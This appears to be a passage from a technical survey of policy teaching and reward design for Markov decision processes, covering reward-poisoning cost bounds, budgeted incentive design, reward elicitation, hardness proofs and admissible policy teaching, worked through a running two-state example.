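The lower bound can still be attained in some problems. Suppose that an agent with the same discount factor starts at a fork where "left" and "right" each lead to a room it can never leave. The designer wants it to go left, and the shortfall is again 0.65. The designer can raise the reward for going left and the reward in the left room by 0.0325 each, and lower the two rewards on the right by the same amount. After discounting, the changes total ten times 0.0325 on each side, which adds 0.325 to the value of going left and takes 0.325 from the value of going right. This closes the whole shortfall at a cost equal to the lower bound.

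The difference comes from how long a departure from the target lasts. At the fork, one choice separates the two streams of reward forever, so a small change in every reward adds up over the agent's lifetime. In the example, an agent that stays in A one step longer and then goes only delays its arrival in B. It still receives most of what the designer adds in B, and only the part it misses favors the target. For a single binding inequality, the absolute values of the entries of w add up to between 2 and 2/(1 − γ), because an agent that follows the target and one that departs from it for the first step collect the same discounted number of rewards, and the second takes an action that the first never takes. The example is at the lower end of this range and the fork is at the upper end.

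The lower and upper bounds are closest when α is near 1. If α equals 1, the lower bound is ½‖χ‖∞, which matches the improved upper bound for ℓ∞, so the ℓ∞ cost is exactly half the largest shortfall. In this case, the agent's choices have no lasting consequences, and the designer can split each change evenly between raising the wanted action and lowering the unwanted one.

The upper bound for ℓ1 can be far too high when one reward affects many states. Suppose a hundred identical rooms replace A, each with a reward of 1 for staying and a "go" that leads to B, and the margin in Q-values is still 0.1. Lowering the reward for staying in each room changes the rewards by 65 in total, which equals ‖χ‖₁. Raising only the reward for staying in B by 0.722 also gives "go" the required margin in all hundred rooms.

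### A bound from the agent's optimal Q-values

The earlier bound by Ma and colleagues measures the target's shortfall differently. They compare actions by the Q-values of an agent that acts optimally under the original rewards, not one that follows the target:

Δ(ε) is the largest value, over all states, of max{0, [the best Q-value among the other actions] − [the Q-value of the target's action] + ε}.

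Their theorem concerns a learner that estimates rewards from stored records, and the theorem's constants depend on the number of records. In the simplest case, with one record for each state-action pair, the cost lies between ½(1 − γ) · Δ(ε) and ½(1 + γ) · Δ(ε) · (|S||A|)^(1/p). For the ℓ∞ norm, the last factor is 1.

To derive the upper bound, we choose the new Q-values and work back to the rewards. Raising the Q-value of the target's action by ½Δ(ε) in every state and lowering all the others by the same amount makes every gap at least ε. Each state's value changes by at most ½Δ(ε), so the rewards that produce the new Q-values differ from the old ones by at most ½Δ(ε) + γ · ½Δ(ε).

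In the example, an optimal agent would lose 10 − 8.1 = 1.9 by going from A and 9 − 8.6 = 0.4 by staying in B. With the margin ε, Δ(ε) is 2.

| Norm | Lower bound from χ | Lower bound from Δ(ε) | Cheapest change | Upper bound from χ | Upper bound from Δ(ε) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 0.0325 | 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 7.6 |
| ℓ2 | 0.0325 | 0.1 | 0.482 | 0.65 | 3.8 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.0325 | 0.1 | 0.325 | 0.65 | 1.9 |

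Here the optimal Q-values give the better lower bound and the target's Q-values the better upper bound. In other cases, the target's Q-values can give the better lower bound. Suppose the target goes from a junction to a room where it keeps taking an action that lowers its reward by 1 at every step. The room next door is identical except that it has no such action. An optimal agent would avoid the bad action, so for it the two rooms are equally good and the choice at the junction does not matter. For an agent that follows the target, the first room is worth 10 less. The shortfall at the junction is then 0.9 · 10 = 9 by the target's Q-values and 0 by the optimal ones. By the optimal Q-values, the only shortfall is 1, in the room itself. These figures do not include any margin.

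Both measures are easy to compute, so for a quick estimate a designer can take the higher of the two lower bounds and the lower of the two upper bounds. But solving the program is also quick, and it gives the actual cost and the rewards that achieve it. The bounds are more useful for seeing why a target policy has a high cost.

### Simulations from 2020

Rakhsha and colleagues tested the program on two small simulated worlds. The first is a chain of four states with the actions "left" and "right". The reward depends only on the state. It is 0.5 in the two middle states and −0.5 in the last, and they varied it between −5 and 5 in the first. An action moves the agent as intended with probability 0.9, and otherwise the agent lands in a state picked at random. The target policy is to go right everywhere. The second world is a navigation task with nine states and two actions per state. Three states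 have a reward of −2.5, two have 1, and three have 0, and they again varied the reward of the ninth.

The experiments used a discount factor of 0.99, varied the score margin from 0 to 1 and measured cost with the ℓ∞ norm. The reward attack succeeded at every margin, as the theory guarantees, and its cost rose with the margin. Attacks on transitions alone became impossible in the chain once the margin exceeded 0.75. Attacks on both together could have a much lower cost than attacks on rewards alone, but that comparison depends on how the two kinds of change are weighted. Here a unit of reward change counted three times as much as a unit of change in transition probabilities.

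In the average-reward experiments of the shorter paper, Rakhsha and colleagues found that the full program could cost much less than the version that leaves the target's rewards unchanged. Under ℓ∞ it always costs at most half as much, by the equal-raise argument above, and any further saving depends on the environment.

In both worlds, the outcomes of two actions aimed at different states overlap only when the landing is random, which has probability 0.1, so α is 0.1. At a discount factor of 0.99, the lower bound is then about 0.055 · ‖χ‖∞ and the improved upper bound for ℓ∞ is 0.5 · ‖χ‖∞. Even in these simple worlds, the bounds on the cost differ by a factor of about nine.

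The run times support the claim that the reward-only problem is easy. On chains of 4, 50 and 100 states, the solver took 0.01, 0.14 and 0.61 seconds. Attacking rewards and transitions together is not a convex problem, and an approximate method took 8 seconds for 4 states and 273 seconds for 100. A chain of 100 states and two actions has only 200 rewards, so these run times are weak evidence about worlds too large to list state by state.

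### Why every policy should visit every state

The proofs of Rakhsha and colleagues assume that the agent visits every state under every policy, and the random landings in their simulated worlds guarantee this. For the average-reward results, the assumption ensures that a policy's score doesn't depend on where the agent starts. Without it, the score can depend on the start, as in the two-state example, where an agent that stays wherever it is earns 1 per step if it starts in A and 0.5 if it starts in B.

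With discounting, the program only requires that the agent reach every state under the target, as it does in the example when it starts in A. But the general upper bound in the longer paper is uninformative even there. To allow for altered transitions, Rakhsha and colleagues enlarge the margin by a factor that depends on the longest discounted travel time between any two states under the target. An agent following the target never gets from B back to A, so that time takes its maximum value of 1/(1 − γ) = 10 and the factor becomes infinite. The simpler bound ‖χ‖p still applies if the designer doesn't change the transitions.

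States that the agent rarely reaches cause a more practical problem, because a score margin requires a large gap in Q-values there. Suppose the agent starts in B 99 times out of 100 and otherwise in A. For a score margin of 0.1, the shortfall in A rises from 0.65 to 10.55, and so does the ℓ1 cost of the cheapest change. The designer would have to lower the reward for staying in A from 1 to −9.55. The cost grows without limit as the chance of starting in A goes to zero.

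With a margin of 0.1 in Q-values, the cost remains 0.65 whatever the starting state. This margin is enough for an agent that compares actions state by state with small errors. The designer needs the higher-cost score margin only if the agent chooses among whole policies and may settle for one whose score is nearly the best.

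## Paying an agent within a budget, when its preferences are known and when they are not

A designer who pays in money has to consider how much the agent will collect. Zhang and Parkes attach a non-negative incentive Δ(s) to each state s and require the expected discounted payment, under the policy the incentives induce, to stay within a limit Dmax. In their paper on value-based policy teaching, they also cap the incentive in any one state.

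### Buying one particular policy

If the target is fixed, the designer knows in advance how often a compliant agent will visit each state. Let m(s) be the expected discounted number of visits to s from the start under π†. The total payment is then linear in the incentives, and the designer solves

minimise Σ m(s) Δ(s) over Δ, subject to: Δ(s) ≥ 0 for every state s, Σ m(s) Δ(s) ≤ Dmax, and π† beats every other action by the margin ε under the rewards R + Δ.

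The last condition stands for the inverse-optimality inequalities, so this is a linear program. If it has no solution, the designer cannot get the agent to adopt the target policy at that margin within his budget.

Suppose the designer in the two-state example can pay for actions as well as states, an extension that Zhang and Parkes consider trivial. He pays g for going from A to B and x for each step of staying in B. An agent that starts in A and follows the target collects g once and then x at every later step. After discounting, the payments of x are worth 9x, so the total payment is g + 9x. For a margin of 0.1 in A, he needs 0.1g + 0.9x ≥ 0.65. The total payment is ten times the left side, so he has to pay at least 6.5 however he divides it between g and x.

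Of the 6.5, 5.5 compensates the agent for giving up the 10 it could earn by ignoring the incentives and staying in A, since the target is worth only 4.5 to it. The margin adds the other 1, because an agent that stays in A one more step before leaving gets 1 + 0.9 · V(A), which is 0.1 less than V(A) only if V(A) is 11.

| Payment for going | Payment per step in B | Total payment | Gap in A | Gap in B |
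|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.722 | 6.5 | 0.1 | 2.32 |
| 1 | 0.611 | 6.5 | 0.1 | 1.21 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 6.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The designer does best to put all the money on staying in B, where the same amount creates the widest gap. If he pays more than 2 for going, he also has to pay more in B to stop the agent from returning for another bonus, and the total rises above 6.5. Even a one-time bonus for going is not enough on its own, because once in B the agent would gain 5 from staying and 9 from going back, so it would go back.

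The same reasoning gives the minimum total payment for any policy when payments can depend on actions. Non-negative incentives never reduce what the agent can earn by ignoring them, so the designer has to pay at least the value that the agent gives up by following the policy. This amount is also enough. In each state, the designer pays the difference between the agent's best Q-value and the Q-value of the wanted action, both calculated with the original rewards and optimal play afterwards. The agent is then indifferent between the wanted action and its best alternative in every state. In the example, the payments are 10 − 8.1 = 1.9 for going and 9 − 8.6 = 0.4 per step in B, for a discounted total of 1.9 + 9 · 0.4 = 5.5. Adding ε to each payment creates the margin and raises the total by at most ε/(1 − γ).

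### Payments and threats

A designer who can fine the agent does not need to spend any money. If he announces a fine of 0.65 for staying in A, the agent goes to B and stays there, so he never collects the fine. The target policy is then worth 4.5 to the agent, compared with 11 under the payments. The designer can also combine fines and payments. Each 0.1 of threatened fine reduces the payments by 1, so with a fine of 0.3 he has to pay only 3.5.

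The ban on negative incentives rules this out. Economists call a similar condition limited liability, which *Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types* (2025) defines as payments always flowing from the designer to the agent. Limited liability fits a shop and its customers better than it fits an attacker who edits a learner's rewards, for whom the cut is the obvious choice. If the agent is free to leave, a threat may also drive it away. An agent with an outside option worth 5 would accept the payments but not the fine.

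A promise of payment can also cost nothing. Zhang and colleagues found it surprising that, in Monderer and Tennenholtz's work on games, the designer need not pay out the money he offers when the players behave as desired. There is less room for this with one agent, because promising payment for an unwanted action only makes that action more attractive. But a promise can help in states that the agent never reaches, if the designer wants the target policy to be optimal there as well. Suppose the agent in the example starts in B. If the designer pays only for staying in B, he has to pay 0.722 per step, or 7.22 in total. If he also promises 2 for going from A to B, he has to pay only 0.5 per step, or 5 in total. The agent never goes to A, so it never collects the 2.

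### The best policy a budget can buy

Parents may want their child to take the best route home that their budget allows, rather than one particular route. Zhang and Parkes model this by giving the designer his own reward function G. He looks for an incentive function Δ and a policy with the highest possible value under G. The policy must be optimal for the agent under R + Δ, and the payments under it must stay within Dmax.

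A larger budget now helps the designer only when it reaches the cost of another policy. In the example, suppose that the designer earns 1 for every step the agent spends in B. Getting the agent to go to B and stay there costs 5.5. With less than that, the designer can't get the agent to B at all, because the only other policy that takes it there is going back and forth, which costs more. An agent that goes back and forth gives up the whole 10, so the designer has to pay it 10, as a bonus of 1.9 for going to B, collected on every round trip (1.9/0.19 = 10). That is nearly twice as much money for about half as much discounted time in B, 4.7 steps instead of 9.

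Choosing among policies becomes hard when there are many states. Zhang and Parkes prove that the problem is NP-hard, which means that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would also give polynomial-time algorithms for a large class of problems for which none is known. They start from KNAPSACK, the problem of choosing items with values vᵢ and weights cᵢ to maximize total value while keeping total weight within a capacity C. Then they build a world in which the agent considers the items one at a time and takes or leaves each. With n items, this world has 2n + 2 states, made up of a start, an end, and two states per item, one for having taken it and one for having left it.

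In the state for taking item i, the agent's reward is −cᵢ · γ⁻ⁱ and the designer's is vᵢ · γ⁻ⁱ. The agent reaches this state after i steps, so discounting cancels the factor γ⁻ⁱ, and taking the item lowers the agent's discounted return by cᵢ and raises the designer's by vᵢ. Without an incentive, the agent takes no items. An incentive of cᵢ · γ⁻ⁱ is just enough to make it take item i, and adds cᵢ to the expected payment. With Dmax = C, the designer's best choice of which items to pay for solves the knapsack problem.

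A made-up case with three items shows that buying the items with the most value per unit of weight can fail. Let the weights be 6, 5 and 5, the values 7, 5 and 5, and the capacity 10. The first item gives the most value per unit of weight, but buying it leaves a capacity of 4, which is too little for either of the others. The designer does better to buy the other two, which are worth 10 together. This problem would not arise if the designer could buy four fifths of an item by having the agent take it with probability 0.8. But an agent takes an item with a probability strictly between 0 and 1 only if it is indifferent, and an indifferent agent need not use the designer's probability.

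The problem is no easier when the designer maximises his value minus the payments, as long as he still has a spending limit. Zhang and Parkes left open how hard this version is without the limit.

### Binary variables for the agent's choices

Zhang and Parkes solve the problem with a mixed integer program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. For each state s and action a, the variable X(s, a) is 1 if the agent takes a in s and 0 otherwise, and the variables for each state add up to 1. The program tracks Q-values for the agent under R + Δ, for the designer under G, and for the payments.

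In every state, the designer's value has to equal the Q-value of the action that the agent takes. Written directly, V_G(s) = Σ Q_G(s, a) · X(s, a), with the sum over actions, but this multiplies two unknowns and so is not linear. The program replaces it with two inequalities for each action:

Q_G(s, a) − M(1 − X(s, a)) ≤ V_G(s) ≤ Q_G(s, a) + M(1 − X(s, a)).

M is a constant larger than any possible difference between V_G(s) and Q_G(s, a). If X(s, a) is 1, the terms with M vanish and V_G(s) equals Q_G(s, a). If X(s, a) is 0, the inequalities hold automatically. The program constrains the payments in the same way. For the agent's own values, it also requires V(s) ≥ Q(s, a) for every action, so X(s, a) can be 1 only for an action with the highest Q-value.

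M should be as small as possible, because solvers for such programs start by letting the X variables take fractional values, and a large M makes those fractional solutions nearly meaningless. Zhang and Parkes therefore compute M from the highest and lowest values the agent could have. In the example, with a cap of 2 on each incentive, the agent's values lie between 0 and (2 + 1)/(1 − 0.9) = 30, so M is 30. To rule out ties, they add the constraint that every action the agent does not take is worth at least ε less to it than the action it takes.

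The program was tested on a simulated child who walks home from school across a small grid. The child can move in four directions or stay put. It values a park on the way at 0.5 to 1.5 and home at 1 to 2, while its parents value the park at −1.5 to −0.5 and home at 2 to 4. The spending limit was usually too low to get the child to walk straight home but high enough to get it to stop in the park and then go home. The solver took about 20 seconds with 16 states and 4 to 7 minutes with 20, and the growth looked exponential. These times are from 2008 on a Pentium IV, and a current machine and solver would be much faster. Greater speed alone would not change the exponential trend, and each additional state multiplies the number of policies by five.

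### Learning what the agent wants from what it does

The methods so far assume that the designer knows the agent's rewards, but usually he does not. Zhang and Parkes chose not to ask the agent for them, because an agent can hardly put a number on each state when the states depend on each other, and a designer who cannot dictate the agent's actions can hardly make it answer questions. In their method, active indirect elicitation, the designer offers incentives and learns about the rewards from the agent's response. The method assumes that the designer knows the transitions and sees the agent's policy.

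For a fixed target, the method in Zhang and Parkes's workshop paper works as follows:

1. The designer observes the agent's policy and writes down the inequalities that any reward function has to satisfy to explain it.
2. He picks a reward function R̂ that satisfies them all, together with affordable incentives that would make an agent with rewards R̂ adopt the target with margin ε.
3. He offers these incentives. If the agent adopts the target, he stops.
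4. Otherwise he adds the inequalities that explain the agent's new policy under its true rewards plus the incentives, and returns to step 2. If no affordable guess is left, he concludes that he cannot buy the target.

Suppose that the designer in the example can spend at most 7 and knows everything except the agent's reward r for staying in A, which is 1. At the start the agent stays in A and returns there from B. It prefers returning, worth 0.9 · 10r, to staying in B, worth 5, so r is at least 0.556. With a margin of 0.1, the designer's budget covers values of r up to 1.05. He guesses 0.8 and offers 0.5 per step for staying in B. The target policy is now worth 9 from A, but staying in A is worth 10, so the agent stays. The designer learns that r is at least 0.9. He next guesses 0.98 and offers 0.7 per step. The target policy is now worth 10.8 from A, and the agent goes to B and stays there.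 The designer pays 6.3 in total without learning r exactly.

He stops at the first incentives that work, even if lower ones would also work. If he had guessed 1.05 first, he would have paid the full 7. The workshop paper drops the aim of minimizing payments when the rewards are unknown.

Value-based teaching needs one more step. If the agent responds as predicted, the designer's guess about its rewards is consistent with the response, but he may still be able to afford a better policy under the agent's true rewards. He therefore records the best value he has obtained so far and considers only guesses under which he could induce a policy worth at least κ more, where κ is a tolerance he chooses. He stops when no such guess is left. The best policy he has induced is then worth at most κ less than the best one he could have induced with margin ε had he known the rewards.

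### Why the guessing ends

The process is finite because of the margin ε by which the incentives, under a guess R̂, make the target beat every alternative. Let δ = ε(1 − γ)/(2γ). If a reward function differs from R̂ by less than δ in every state, the value of each state differs by less than δ/(1 − γ), so the discounted difference between the next states of two actions changes by less than 2γδ/(1 − γ) = ε. An agent with those rewards would therefore also have adopted the target. If the actual agent did something else, the designer can rule out the whole cube of reward functions within δ of R̂, and only finitely many such cubes fit into the space of possible rewards. In value-based teaching, a response that confirms the guess raises the best value so far by at least κ, which can also happen only finitely often.

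Zhang and Parkes measure the size of the problem by (Rmax/δ)^|S|, where Rmax is the largest reward the agent might have. This number is finite but can be very large. With 16 states, a discount factor of 0.7, a margin of 0.01 and an Rmax of 4, it is about 10⁵² cubes.

A better choice of guess brings this down. The inequalities always leave a convex set of reward functions, and the designer can guess its centroid, which is its centre of mass. By a theorem of Grünbaum from 1960, any cut through the centroid of a convex set leaves at least 1/e of the volume, about 37%, on each side. Every failed offer therefore removes at least 37% of the remaining volume, and the number of rounds is at most

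|S| · log_b(Rmax/δ), with b = 1/(1 − 1/e) ≈ 1.58.

With the numbers above, this comes to 263 rounds. Computing the centroid exactly is intractable in general, but averaging random points from the set does nearly as well with high probability. The number of points needed is proportional to |S|, and drawing them takes polynomial time. This logarithmic convergence is a main result of *Policy Teaching Through Reward Function Learning* (Zhang and colleagues, 2009), which also covers designers who see only part of the agent's behaviour or care about only part of the policy. The convergence result is for a prescribed target policy. For value-based teaching, the 2008 proof gives only the much weaker bound from counting cubes.

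The sampling takes on the order of |S|⁶ steps, so Zhang and Parkes recommend a heuristic in practice. The designer looks for a guess at the agent's rewards that satisfies all the inequalities so far, and for incentives that make the desired policy best under that guess, both by the largest possible margin. If the agent then refuses, the designer can rule out a large region around the guess. A penalty on the size of the guessed rewards keeps the solver from widening the margins by scaling everything up.

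On the simulated child, with 10 random instances per setting and at most 16 states, this two-sided heuristic needed fewer than 7 rounds on average at every size. The heuristic that chose guesses only for their promised value to the parents did badly on the smaller instances. On the larger ones, all four heuristics averaged under 15 rounds. For a fixed target, Zhang and Parkes report about 10 rounds for worlds of up to 100 states, in a simulation where an advertiser wants a publisher to arrange a website's links as it prefers. In all of these tests, the agent was a program that planned perfectly and kept the same rewards throughout, as the proofs require. The round counts therefore measure how good the guesses are, but they are weak evidence of how people or learning programs would respond.

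Other researchers have since relaxed the assumption that the agent plans. In *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents* (2025), Huang, Thoma and colleagues design added rewards for groups of agents without knowing how those agents learn. The rewards can depend on what has happened so far.

### Changing things other than rewards

The environment-design framework of Zhang and colleagues extends the guessing method to other changes to the environment, such as parents locking the park gate. The agent has fixed parameters, such as its preferences and abilities, and a known rule that turns these parameters and the environment into a decision. The designer has a set of permitted changes and a goal function that assigns a number to each pair of a decision and a change. Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent with several equally good decisions takes the one that is worst for the designer, the opposite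 of what Ben-Porat and colleagues assume.

If the designer does not know the parameters, he runs a binary search on the goal. He sets a level halfway between what he has achieved and the most he could hope for, and keeps guessing parameters and making changes until he either reaches the level or has no guess left. If there are finitely many possible parameters, N of them, this takes at most

⌈log₂⌈(Gu − Gl)/κ⌉⌉ + N

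rounds, where Gu and Gl are the highest and lowest possible values of the goal and the result is within κ of the best. Each round either moves the search or eliminates at least one candidate. With a range of 100, a tolerance of 1 and 1,000 candidates, the limit is 1,007 rounds.

For continuous parameters, the designer considers only changes whose predicted effect survives small errors in the guess, so each failure again lets him discard a cube. Zhang and colleagues also prove a logarithmic version, which requires that the set of remaining parameters stay convex and that the designer can efficiently find a plane separating this set from a discarded guess. Both conditions hold when the agent solves a linear program and the designer alters its costs, such as the time or money that a task takes. They also hold for incentives in an MDP.

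The 2008 workshop paper argues that the guessing still ends if the designer changes the available actions or the transitions, because the agent's reward remains the only unknown. It warns that finding the environments that induce a given policy may then take a lot of computation.

### Agents that hold out for more

All of these methods assume that the agent is myopic. An agent that understands the method may want to refuse a good offer to get a better one next.

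In the example, the designer with a budget of 7 offered 0.7 per step, and the agent accepted and got a value of 10.8. If the agent had refused, the designer would have concluded that r is at least 1.08, which is more than his budget covers, and given up. The agent would then have got a value of only 10, so refusing would have been a mistake.

With a budget of 9 and the same two offers, holding out can benefit the agent. After the refusal, the designer guesses that r is 1.1 and offers 0.833 per step, which makes the target worth 12 to the agent. If the agent waits n steps for that offer, earning 1 per step in A, holding out is worth 10 + 2 · 0.9ⁿ. This exceeds the 10.8 from accepting the first offer as long as n is at most 8. If the designer takes longer than that to revise the offer, the agent has no incentive to hold out, at least for this agent and this step.

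Zhang and Parkes reply that a simple teaching rule can still bring a strategic agent to the target if the agent is patient enough and the target is affordable. Zhang and colleagues explain that an agent that prefers any incentives to none may try to influence the offers, but also wants the designer to keep making them. Their argument assumes that the designer cares only whether the agent adopts the target, not how much he pays within his limit. It therefore supports the claim that the agent will adopt the target, but does not show that the designer will pay little, and a patient agent might extract most of the 9. For value-based teaching, Zhang and Parkes leave strategic agents to future work. They count myopia among the assumptions that can fail slightly without much harm, but the example suggests that the harm depends on how far the budget exceeds the necessary payment and how quickly offers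 follow each other.

### Near-optimal bonuses in special worlds

The mixed integer program finds the best policy but becomes too slow as the number of states grows. Ben-Porat and colleagues look for environments in which a polynomial-time algorithm can come close to the best policy. Their budget B limits the bonuses offered, but they say that their methods also work when it limits the bonuses that the agent actually collects.

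Their hardness proof is again a reduction from KNAPSACK, but it uses a much shallower world. Chance sends the agent to one of n states, where it can go right at no cost, or go left, which costs it cᵢ and gives the designer vᵢ. The agent makes only one decision, but the problem is hard because the designer must choose in which states to pay the agent to go left before chance selects one. In a tree without chance, each policy leads to one leaf, so the designer can compare the leaves. Zhang and Parkes's construction also has no chance, but its paths merge, so 2n + 2 states give 2ⁿ different paths.

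For trees with chance, where every state has exactly one predecessor, Ben-Porat and colleagues use the fact, noted earlier, that the cheapest bonuses for a policy leave the agent with exactly the value it had without them in every state. The bonus needed to change its action in a state therefore does not depend on the bonuses further down the tree. Their algorithm, STAR, works from the leaves to the root. It divides the budget into small units and computes, for each state and each amount, the highest value the designer can get from there on. It tries every action, deducts the bonus for that action and splits the rest optimally among the possible next states. Rounding the bonuses to whole units wastes a little of the budget, but with (1 + α)B the designer gets at least what the best solution achieves with B. The running time is polynomial in the number of states and in 1/α.

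STAR fails when paths merge, because a state with two predecessors would get two different budgets. For worlds without chance, the second algorithm, DFAR, therefore computes the pairs of agent and designer values attainable from each state, and drops every pair that is worse than another on both values. At the end it keeps only the pairs within budget, which are those where the agent gives up no more than B by following the policy. In one example, the agent's favourite path gives the agent 8 and the designer 2, another path gives them 7 and 3.5, and the designer's favourite gives them 6 and 5. With a budget of 1 the designer can get 3.5, and with a budget of 2 he can get 5. If rewards are rounded to multiples of ε and the agent acts for H steps, DFAR comes within Hε of the optimum with Hε of extra budget.

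They tested DFAR on 10,000 random worlds, each with five layers of ten states and ten actions per state. Without any budget, the designer got 2.5 on average, the expected sum of five random rewards between 0 and 1. As the rounding became finer, DFAR's result approached the optimum found by searching every path. This confirms that the algorithm works, but because the two parties' rewards were independent random numbers, it doesn't show how much a budget would help the designer in any real relationship.

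Both algorithms leave the agent indifferent and assume it will choose in the designer's favour. In worlds without cycles, bonuses for the wanted actions can break the ties at an arbitrarily small extra cost.

### When the designer cannot see the agent's actions or beliefs

*The Power of Information for Intermediate States in Contract Design* (2026) divides research on contracts in MDPs into models with a global budget, like those above, and models in which payments come out of the designer's profit. In the example, a designer who earns G for every step the agent spends in B profits from the target if 9G is more than 5.5, which means G must be above about 0.61.

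In most economic models of contracts, the designer cannot see the agent's actions and can pay only for results, a problem known as moral hazard. In *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the agent's hidden action leads to an outcome with some probability, and the contract sets a payment for each outcome. If one party's policy is fixed, the other faces an ordinary MDP whose transitions and rewards include the first party's behaviour, so standard planning methods apply to each side separately. In the two-state example, hiding the agent's actions does not change the price, because the designer can pay 0.722 for every step the agent spends in B and needs to see only the agent's state.

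The problem is harder when the results are noisy. *Moral Hazard in LTI Dynamics* (2026) studies an agent that runs a linear system with either low or high effort. The designer cannot observe the effort, so he watches the system for a set number of steps and makes one of two payments, depending on whether a statistical test of the record indicates high effort. He first finds the best contract that induces high effort, then checks whether high effort is worth what that contract pays.

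The designer may also be wrong about what the agent believes. Zhang and Parkes's elicitation method assumes that the transitions are known and shared, so the designer only has to infer the rewards. In *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (2026), the designer and the agent have different transition models, and the designer has to learn the agent's model to write a suitable contract. In the example, suppose the agent wrongly believes that going from A works only half the time and otherwise leaves it in A. The offer of 0.722 per step in B then makes the target worth exactly 10 to the agent, the same as staying. To restore the margin of 0.1, the designer has to offer 0.844 per step. Because going in fact always works, the designer pays 7.6 instead of 6.5.

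## Accepting any policy from a permitted set

Designers often care more about what an agent must not do than about exactly what it does. Parents, for example, may let a child take any route home that avoids the main road. Banihashem and colleagues call this problem admissible policy teaching. The designer bans certain actions in certain states, and the permitted set contains every policy that obeys the bans. The designer wants a small reward change that keeps the agent inside this set while it does well by the original rewards, which still describe the task.

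Instead of setting bans, other designers specify a set of target states. *On the Complexity of Sequential Incentive Design* (2020) studies a designer who doesn't know what motivates the agent and accepts any behaviour that brings it to the target set with the highest possible probability. The designer minimises the worst-case payment.

### The designer's objective

Banihashem and colleagues assume an agent that may fall slightly short of the optimum. It adopts some policy whose score under the changed rewards is less than ε below the highest, and the designer cannot tell which. All these near-optimal policies therefore have to be permitted. The designer solves

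minimise over R′ the largest value of ‖R′ − R‖₂ − λ · ρ(π, R) among the near-optimal policies π, subject to: every near-optimal policy is permitted.

The weight λ ≥ 0 is the amount of reward change that the designer would accept for one more unit of original score. If λ is 0, the designer considers only the amount of reward change. Taking the largest value guards against an agent that picks the near-optimal policy the designer likes least. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) addresses a similar problem, in which several policies are equally good for the agent but only some of them suit the designer.

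A policy is permitted if it takes no banned action in any state it visits, regardless of what it would do in other states. Banihashem and colleagues add that in practice the bans could apply only to states whose occupancy exceeds some small threshold.

The constraint requires only that every near-optimal policy be permitted, not that every permitted policy be near-optimal, so the problem is solvable whenever a permitted policy exists. The designer can assign a reward of t to that policy's actions in the states it visits and zero to everything else, which gives the policy a score of t. Every policy outside the set takes a banned action in some state it visits and gets zero reward there, so it scores at most t(1 − μ), where μ is its occupancy of that state. For large enough t, the difference exceeds ε.

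Sometimes no reward function can make every permitted policy optimal without making others optimal too. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) gives an example with two states and two actions, in which a designer permits every policy except the one that takes action 2 in both states. If the three permitted policies are all optimal, both actions are equally good in each state, so the fourth policy is optimal too.

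Suppose the designer in the two-state example bans staying in A. An agent that starts in A can then either go to B and stay there or go back and forth. The first policy has an original score of 0.45, and the second has a score of 0. With a score margin of 0.1, the ℓ2 cost of making the first policy the best one is 0.482, compared with 0.923 for the second. The ban therefore leads to the same target policy as before, whatever the value of λ.

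### Why a set is harder than a single policy

In the example, only two policies obey the ban, so the designer can compare them directly. But the number of permitted policies can grow exponentially with the number of states, and no single convex program covers them all.

The reward changes that make a given target policy optimal form a convex set, so any weighted average of two successful changes also succeeds. This can fail when the designer accepts several policies. In the example, the designer can raise the reward for staying in B to 1.2, which makes going there and staying worth 10.8, or add a bonus of 2 for going, which makes going back and forth worth about 10.5. Either change makes the agent leave A, where staying is worth 10. Halfway between the two changes, the bonus is 1 and the reward for staying in B is 0.85. Going and staying is then worth 8.65 and going back and forth about 5.3,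 so the agent stays in A, which is banned.

The successful changes thus form a union of convex regions, one for each permitted policy. The designer can easily find the least-cost change within a region, but first has to find the right region. With two permitted actions in each of 20 states, there can be more than a million regions.

Banihashem and colleagues prove that no clever search avoids this difficulty in general. For any constant p between 0 and 1, it is NP-hard to distinguish problems with a minimum cost of at most ξ from problems with a minimum cost above

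ξ · √((|S||A|)^(1−p)).

Therefore, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a cost within this factor of the minimum. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and p = 0.1, the factor is about 63. The result holds for λ = 0 and for any fixed margin and discount factor. It does not depend on a spending limit, unlike the knapsack results of Zhang and Parkes and of Ben-Porat and colleagues.

### The covering puzzle behind the proof

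The proof uses an NP-complete problem called exact cover by 3-sets. Given 3k elements and a list of three-element subsets, the task is to decide whether k of the subsets together contain every element exactly once. Banihashem and colleagues construct an environment in which a low-cost reward change exists only if the answer is yes.

The agent first moves at random to a state that represents one of the elements. There it can take a permitted action, which leads to the state of any subset containing that element, or a banned action, which leads elsewhere. The permitted actions fall short of the required margin by almost exactly γ. If the designer raises the reward in a subset's state by 1, moving there becomes worth γ more, which closes the shortfall for all three elements of that subset.

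A checking state stops the designer from raising every subset's reward. The agent sometimes reaches this state by chance, and the banned action there leads to a random subset state. Raising any subset's reward therefore makes the banned action more attractive. The rewards are set so that the raises can total about k before the agent prefers that action.

If an exact cover exists, the designer raises the rewards of its k subsets by 1 each, at an ℓ2 cost of √k. If none exists, any choice of raises fails. When the raises total k + ½ or more, the banned action in the checking state is too attractive. When they total less, at most k subsets can have raises close to 1. These subsets leave at least one element uncovered, and the permitted moves for that element are still not good enough.

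A made-up example has six elements and the subsets {1, 2, 3}, {3, 4, 5} and {1, 5, 6}. No two of these cover all six elements, so the designer would have to raise each of the three rewards by 1, but the checking state allows a total increase of only about 2.

He could still make up the shortfall by changing the rewards in the element states or the checking state directly. Banihashem and colleagues raise the cost of doing this by adding many copies of these states, each of which needs its own reward changes. With enough copies, the total cost exceeds √k by the factor in the theorem.

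In large versions of this world, the agent's best policy already obeys the bans under the original rewards. The only cost comes from securing the required margin, and even that cost is hard to approximate. The designer could easily compute the least-cost change if he knew which subset each element should use, so choosing the subsets is the hard part.

### Committing to one permitted policy

A more manageable version has the designer choose a permitted policy π along with the rewards:

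minimise ‖R′ − R‖₂ − λ · ρ(π, R) over permitted policies π and rewards R′, subject to: every near-optimal policy agrees with π in the states that π visits.

This surrogate problem is stricter, because π now has to beat the other permitted policies as well. Any solution to it also satisfies the original constraint, and its objective value is at most

(ε/μmin) · √(|S||A|)

worse than the best possible. Here μmin is the smallest positive occupancy that any policy gives to any state.

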